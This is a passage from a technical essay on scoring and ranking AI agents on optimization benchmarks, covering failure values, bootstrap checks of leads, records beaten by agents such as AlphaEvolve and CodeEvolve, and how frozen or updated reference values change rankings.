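Grok 4.6 ranks first when *f*, the value of a failure as a fraction of the value of the expert's solution, is below about 0.40, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first above that. GLM-5.3-Flash passes Grok only when *f* is above 0.90. Setting *f* to zero fits a client who has no other plan. If the client can keep using an old plan that is half as good as the expert's, 0.5 is more realistic, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first.

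Wang and colleagues checked 21 versions of their score and found the same order of models in all of them. The main score is one of the 21, and the other 20 penalize low scores more heavily. The test therefore doesn't cover versions that treat failure more leniently, and the leader changes under those.

With average ranks, a failed run gets last place or ties for it, which worsens an agent's average more when more agents are compared. *OptiCom* keeps zero scores in its rankings instead of treating them as missing. It also ranks methods by both their best run and their mean run, and its own method has average ranks of 1.72 and 2.08, respectively. An unreliable agent may look much better when ranked by its best run.

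### Checking whether a lead is stable

One agent's lead over another may be due to luck in the runs or to the choice of tasks, which need separate checks. The check for runs keeps the tasks fixed and recomputes the suite scores with runs drawn at random, with replacement, from those recorded for each task. The check for tasks draws a new set of the same size from the suite, again with replacement, so some tasks repeat and others drop out. Repeating either procedure thousands of times is called bootstrapping, and the middle 95% of the resulting leads is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If this interval includes zero, the results don't clearly separate the two agents.

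Both agents must be scored on the same tasks in every draw. Otherwise, one agent could get the easy tasks and the other the hard ones, which would exaggerate the uncertainty. If some tasks are closely related, drawing whole groups is better, because ten variants of one routing problem provide less evidence than ten unrelated problems.

The five-task challenge is small enough to check all 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to draw five tasks in order with replacement. GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 1,688 of them, or 54%. Removing any one of the machine-learning task, the database task or the numerical function would put DeepSeek first. Five tasks are too few for a bootstrap to give a reliable interval, but these results are enough to show that Astra's lead is weak.

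Another check is to reduce the influence of extreme results. Rofin and colleagues, citing Agarwal and colleagues (2021), note that leading systems may beat the others only on outlier tasks. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of an agent's scores and averages the rest. It discards less information than the median, which depends on only one or two middle scores.

The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of an agent's scores, which with five tasks means 1.25 scores at each end. If we round this down and remove one score at each end, DeepSeek leads by 0.599 to 0.598. If we also remove a quarter of the weight of the next score at each end, GPT-6 Astra leads by 0.600 to 0.596. A lead that depends on the rounding is too small to take seriously. Rounding matters less in a larger suite, but the interquartile mean still leaves out an agent's best results,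 which may include a breakthrough on a hard task.

Colombo and colleagues tested stability by drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks 100 times and comparing each ranking with the one from the full set. Borda rankings changed less than rankings by mean score. This favors ranks, but a stable ranking can still be a poor one. The test compared each method with its own full-set ranking, so a rule that always listed agents alphabetically would have passed perfectly.

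Larger suites also have trouble separating close agents. If *s* is the standard deviation of the per-task differences between two agents, the standard error of their mean difference is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

A common rule of thumb is to look for a lead of at least two standard errors. In the five-task challenge, *s* is about 0.16 for the top two models. At that value, a lead would have to be about 0.10 in a suite of 10 tasks and 0.05 in a suite of 40, since quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the standard error. Confirming a lead as small as GPT-6 Astra's, which is less than 0.01, would take around 1,800 tasks. These figures are rough because five tasks don't give a precise estimate of *s*.

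Even with 31 tasks and five runs per task, the top two models on OR-License are hard to separate. Grok 4.6's suite score is 1.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but run-to-run variation alone gives that difference a standard error of at least 1.8 points. This estimate is based on the average standard deviation of repeated runs within a task, which is 13.0 points for Grok 4.6 and 17.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

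Methods that only count wins also need lopsided results to separate two agents. If the agents are equally good and ties don't occur, each has a 50% chance of winning any given task. One agent has to win at least 9 of 10 tasks, or 27 of 40, for the split to be so uneven that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. When many tasks end in a tie, as they can when a benchmark counts targets, only the remaining tasks help separate the agents. If just five tasks have a winner, even a 5–0 result would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

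## Reference values that agents have beaten

Agents now beat many of the human results and records that benchmarks use as reference values. In 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two co-authors applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. One improvement was on the finite field Kakeya problem of finding how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

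AlphaEvolve's values then became references for other systems. Assumpção and colleagues compare them with CodeEvolve's best results on nine tasks:

| Task | Better | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 0.005% better |
| 32 circles in a square | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 0.055% better |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | higher | 2.36583 | 2.36583 | tie |
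| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.93009 | 3.93794 | 0.2% worse |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.94191 | 4.00001 | 1.5% worse |
| 16 points in the plane | lower | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 0.0003% better |
| 14 points in space | lower | 4.16585 | 4.16579 | 0.001% better |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 0.7% worse |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.96102 | 0.88110 | 8.3% worse |

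CodeEvolve beat four of AlphaEvolve's nine published values and tied a fifth. All four improvements are below 0.06%, which is typical of tasks where the record was already close to the best possible value. The comparison uses published values instead of new runs because AlphaEvolve is closed-source.

Agents have continued to beat circle packing records. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents improve a packing program over 15 sessions, then compared the packings for every size from 26 to 100 circles with a dated snapshot of Packomania, an online list of best known packings. Across 60 runs, the agents beat the record at 49 of the 75 sizes and tied it at 24. Another AI agent already held the record for 26 circles.

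### First place, however large the lead

The same experiment, from November 2026, includes AHC039, an AtCoder contest in which a program draws a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether a short statement of values in an agent's instructions affects what it builds. Their best agent on this task was Claude Opus 5 with a statement that favors bold changes over safe ones. These are total scores on the 150 official test cases:

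| Program | Score | Compared with the best human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, from the ALE-Bench leaderboard | 589,508 | +4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the statement, best run | 578,866 | +2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 with the statement, mean of ten runs | 571,927 | +0.9% |
| First-place human | 566,997 | |
| Claude Opus 5 without values, mean of ten runs | 550,220 | −3.0% |

Liang and colleagues list the human score as not directly comparable. The contest took place in 2024, so a model may also have seen published solutions during training.

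ALE-Bench converts an agent's rank among the human contestants to a performance value, so all programs that beat the best human get the same value, whatever their margin. Programs that score 571,927 and 589,508 would both get this first-place value, although the second program's lead over the best human is 4.6 times as large.

*ALE-Bench* nevertheless claims that its benchmark stays meaningful after AI systems surpass the best human experts, because the true optima are out of reach and scores can keep rising. This holds for raw scores on a single problem. The paper adds that users can build leaderboards from raw scores to compare AI agents, although this is "not a built-in feature".

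This is less true of average performance, the recommended suite score. Average performance can still separate two strong agents as long as either of them misses first place in any contest. If both are first in 39 of the 40 contests, the remaining contest alone decides their order, and once both are first in all 40, they tie permanently.

Some contests divide each test-case score by the best participant's, so even the total for a single problem has a limit. ALE-Bench recalculates these ratios with the agent included, so an agent that beats every human on a test case gets 1 for it, however large its lead. Comparing such agents requires the raw scores on individual test cases. Combining 40 such comparisons into one suite score then requires a common scale with its own reference values, which agents can also beat.

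### What updating a reference does to the ranking

One response to a beaten record is to make the new result the reference. Let *s* be an agent's raw score, *b* the baseline, *r* the old reference and *r′* the new one. The agent's gap closed becomes

$$\frac{s-b}{r'-b}=\frac{r-b}{r'-b}\cdot\frac{s-b}{r-b}.$$

The update multiplies every agent's score on the task by the same factor,

$$\lambda=\frac{r-b}{r'-b}.$$

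The new reference is further from the baseline than the old one, so λ is less than 1. The order of the agents on that task stays the same, but the differences between their scores shrink. If the benchmark takes a mean over all tasks, the update changes the agents' overall order just as multiplying this task's weight by λ would.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, each with a baseline of 0 and a reference of 10. Agent P scores 9 and 5, and agent Q scores 6 and 7. A third agent, N, then reaches 20 on the first task, and the designer updates the reference:

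| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| First task, reference 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second task, reference 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean before the update | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| First task, reference 20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean after the update | 0.475 | 0.50 |

Q now leads, although neither P nor Q has produced a new solution. P's advantage on the first task has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, while Q's on the second is still 0.20. The order changes when λ falls below 2/3, which happens when the new record is above 15.

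Most records improve by much less than this, but λ also depends on the distance between the baseline and the record. For CodeEvolve's packing of 26 circles, λ is 0.9998 with a baseline of 2.00, so the update could reverse a ranking only if the scores were nearly tied. With a baseline of 2.63576, the mean of three CodeEvolve runs in a separate test, λ would be 0.45, and the same improvement of 0.00012 would cut the task's weight by more than half.

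Ratios to the best known value lose weight in the same way. In the example with agents A, B and C, B's program takes 0.1 seconds and the record is 2 seconds. If B's time became the record, A's ratio on runtime would fall from 0.80 to 0.04 and C's from 0.25 to 0.0125. A's lead over C on the mean ratio would shrink from 0.18 to 0.007.

The effect on relative gaps depends on the direction of the objective. A relative gap is the distance from the record divided by the record, so on a lower-is-better task, a lower record makes the differences between agents larger. A's gap on runtime would rise from 25% to 2,400% and C's from 300% to 7,900%, and the task would have 20 times its previous weight.

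### Scores that keep their order

A geometric mean of ratios keeps its order when a reference changes, just as it does when a baseline changes. If one task's reference rises from *r* to *r′* in a suite of *T* tasks, every agent's geometric mean *G* changes to

$$G'=\left(\frac{r}{r'}\right)^{1/T}G.$$

In the two-task example, P's geometric mean falls from 0.671 to 0.474 and Q's falls from 0.648 to 0.458, so P stays 3.5% ahead. For a lower-is-better task, the factor contains *r′*/*r* instead.

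A geometric mean of ratios keeps the agents' order when the record changes only if the designer doesn't clip the ratios. Clipping gives a 1 to every agent that has beaten the old record, so a higher record can separate two such agents and change the overall order. A geometric mean of gap closed also keeps the order, but an agent that stays at the baseline on one task gets 0 for the whole suite, and the mean may be undefined for an agent that falls below the baseline.

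Ranks among a fixed set of agents don't use a reference value. P and Q each win one task, so both have an average rank of 1.5 before and after the update. This holds only if N is excluded from the ranking, because adding an agent can change the order of the others.

### Four ways to score a result beyond the reference

A designer who keeps the old reference has to decide how much credit an agent gets for beating it. The table applies four rules to the example's first task, where the baseline is 0 and the reference is 10. The signed gap is normally lower for better results, so the table reverses its sign.

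| Raw score | Clipping | Linear continuation | Exponential tail | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

Suppose N, which reached 20 on the first task, scored 0 on the second. The suite scores are then:

| Rule | P | Q | N | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
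| Clipping | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | P |
| Linear continuation | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 | N |
| Exponential tail | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.46 | N |
| Signed gap | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.33 | P |
| Updated reference | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Q and N |

**Clipping** gives every result beyond the reference the same score. This prevents one extraordinary result, such as one caused by a bug in the scorer, from deciding the ranking, but it also hides real progress. Liang and colleagues score a packing by −log₁₀ of its relative gap to the Packomania record and limit the score to between 0 and 7, so a packing that beats the record scores no higher than one that misses it by one part in ten million. They count new records separately. Agents with the statement in favor of bold changes beat 24 records in at least one of ten runs on sizes they had not seen during development, compared with 10 for agents without values.

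Clipping does no harm when the reference is a proven optimum, because no valid result can beat it. Chen and colleagues clip scores at the known optimum for the numerical functions in AgenticBBO-Bench.

**Linear continuation** keeps the full size of an improvement. N gets 2 on the first task, which is enough to put it in first place even with no progress on the second. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the suite score is for. A laboratory looking for new records may want N, while a company that needs a usable solution to both problems would be better off with P or Q.

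**An exponential tail** gives smaller and smaller rewards for going further. Chen and colleagues use one for machine-learning settings, databases and chip layout, where the optimum is unknown. If *z* is the gap closed, the normalized score is

$$q=\begin{cases}0.6\,z, & 0\le z\le 1,\\[2pt] 1-0.4\,e^{-1.5(z-1)}, & z>1.\end{cases}$$

Matching the reference gives 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is for results beyond it. The constant 1.5 makes the slope the same on both sides of the reference, so the value of an improvement doesn't change suddenly there. The reference is the final result of a standard optimizer, so beating it is a normal outcome. Chen and colleagues don't use the results of the compared agents to set the scale, so adding a new agent can't change the scores of the others.

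The tail still depends on which improvements gap closed can measure. On the runtime task, B's program would score 0.72, and even a program that took no time would score only 0.73.

**A bounded signed gap** works with ratios and needs no baseline. In *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) study this version for lower-is-better tasks:

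$$\varrho=\frac{z-z^*}{z+z^*}.$$

Here *z* is the agent's raw score and *z*\* is the reference. Matching the reference gives 0, taking twice as long gives 1/3, and taking half as long gives −1/3. An agent without a valid solution gets 1, the worst value. B's runtime would get −0.90, so this measure shows a large speedup that gap closed compresses. N does badly on this measure because a 0 on a higher-is-better task, with the sign reversed, gets −1, the lowest possible value.

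The formula works only if all raw scores are positive. As with a plain ratio, changing the unit of the scores doesn't affect the result, but adding a constant to them does.

### Frozen and updated references

If the reference is frozen, scores published in different years stay comparable, and a negative signed gap shows that an agent has beaten the best result known when the reference was set. If the reference is updated, all agents are measured against the strongest result available, but nobody can finalize the scores until the last run is complete, and old scores change whenever someone recalculates them against a newer record.

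Rascoussier and colleagues recommend versioned references, where a benchmark publishes a dated snapshot with a value and a source for every task and puts new records in a new snapshot. Scores from different snapshots should never appear in the same ranking. They also say that a result beyond the frozen reference needs checking, because it may be a real improvement, or the reference may be out of date or belong to a slightly different version of the task. If the reference is a proven optimum, a result beyond it means there is an error somewhere.

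The researchers tested the effect of an update on 8,800 one-hour runs of vehicle-routing programs. The 212 routing problems had delivery time windows and travel times that varied over the day. The main comparison covered four solvers, including KAYROS, which the researchers developed. A fifth setup worked on a simplified version of the problems and was not ranked. An independent checker verified every solution.

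Each run's score was the average signed gap over the hour, so finding a good route early improved it. The researchers scored the same runs twice, against references from before the experiment and against references that included its best results. The update changed 54 of the 212 values. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

| Solver | Frozen references | Updated references | Increase |
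|---|---|---|---|
| KAYROS | 0.0046 | 0.0084 | 0.0038 |
| Timefold | 0.0191 | 0.0228 | 0.0038 |
| Hexaly | 0.0379 | 0.0416 | 0.0037 |
| jsprit | 0.1382 | 0.1416 | 0.0034 |

The update eliminated the negative scores that 148 runs had with the frozen references. It raised KAYROS's score by 83% and jsprit's by 2.5%, and Timefold's score went from 4.2 times KAYROS's to 2.7 times. But the order of the solvers stayed the same. When the problems were split into ten groups by source and size, the update reversed none of the 60 comparisons between pairs of solvers.

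Some routing competitions accept only solutions within 10% of the reference and treat anything worse as no solution. Under this rule, 996 runs got the worst possible score. The ratio of jsprit's average to Hexaly's fell from 3.4 to 1.3, and jsprit moved ahead of Hexaly in one of the ten groups. In this experiment, the acceptance threshold affected the order more than changes to a quarter of the references did.

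One formula uses the absolute difference from the reference, as *FrontierCO* does, so it penalizes solutions that beat the reference. With the frozen references, this raised KAYROS's average by 61% compared with the signed version, because KAYROS had often beaten them. It also reversed the order of one nearly tied pair. The formula's inventor intended it for updated references, which no run can beat.

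### Why one routing study doesn't settle the question

The stable order is partly a property of the score. Rascoussier and colleagues show that the signed gap can also be written with a logarithm, and close to the reference this gives

$$\varrho=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{z}{z^*}\right)\approx\tfrac12\ln z-\tfrac12\ln z^*.$$

Changing *z*\* therefore adds nearly the same amount to every solver's score on that problem, which is why the four increases in the table are so similar. Averaging logarithms ranks solvers in the same order as a geometric mean, and updating *z*\* can't change that order. An update can change the order under mean gap closed, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks that use that metric.

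The updates were also small. An increase of 0.0038 corresponds to references that improved by about 0.8% on average, whereas the record in the example with P and Q doubled. The solvers' scores were far apart, so only a large change could have reversed their overall order. On a suite that includes running times, a record can fall by a factor of 20 on one task while the others barely change.

Finally, all 212 tasks were routing problems with the same objective. In a mixed suite, different agents lead on different tasks, as P and Q do, and updating the reference value for one task changes the balance between the agents' strengths. Rascoussier and colleagues limit their conclusions to the solvers, time budget and objective they tested. A designer can check another benchmark in the same way by rescoring old results, which requires no new runs.

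### Counting new records

In some benchmarks, the goal is to beat the best known result. HorizonMath, introduced by Wang and colleagues, has 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. In some, the agent has to find an exact formula for a number known only approximately. In others, it has to produce an object that nobody has found, such as a matrix with certain properties. On the optimization problems, a solution passes only if it beats the best published one.

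This rule would count four successes in nine tasks if applied to CodeEvolve and AlphaEvolve. The packing that ties AlphaEvolve's, the hexagon packing that is 0.2% worse, and the function that is 8.3% worse would all fail, while an improvement of 0.0003% would pass. Like any threshold, the rule has the drawback of ignoring the size of the difference, but passing has a clear meaning because any solution that passes is a new result. HorizonMath also ranks passing solutions by how much they improve on the old record.

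Most leading models score below 10% on HorizonMath, and part of a score may come from problems already solved, because the benchmark includes some for calibration. Wang and colleagues report six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol. A program can completely verify a better construction, but a formula that matches the known digits of a number is a conjecture until someone proves it.

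A new record changes the test for the next agent. Epoch AI removes problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Wang and colleagues list at 14 problems, once someone has solved them. Suppose an agent solves two of the ten open problems in a benchmark. An identical agent tested a month later would score 0 out of 8 if the designers remove those two problems, or 0 out of 10 if they keep them and raise the records, since it would only tie the new records.

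Leaving the old records in place would give both agents 2 out of 10. But the new solutions may be public by then, and a later agent could pass by copying them. Wang and colleagues argue that HorizonMath resists such contamination because the solutions don't exist in any training data. The paper's appendix describes the solutions for the six problems with new results, so those problems lose this protection once the paper is public. A fair comparison would test both agents against the same snapshot, without access to later solutions. This is difficult if the second model's training data is more recent than the first agent's discoveries.
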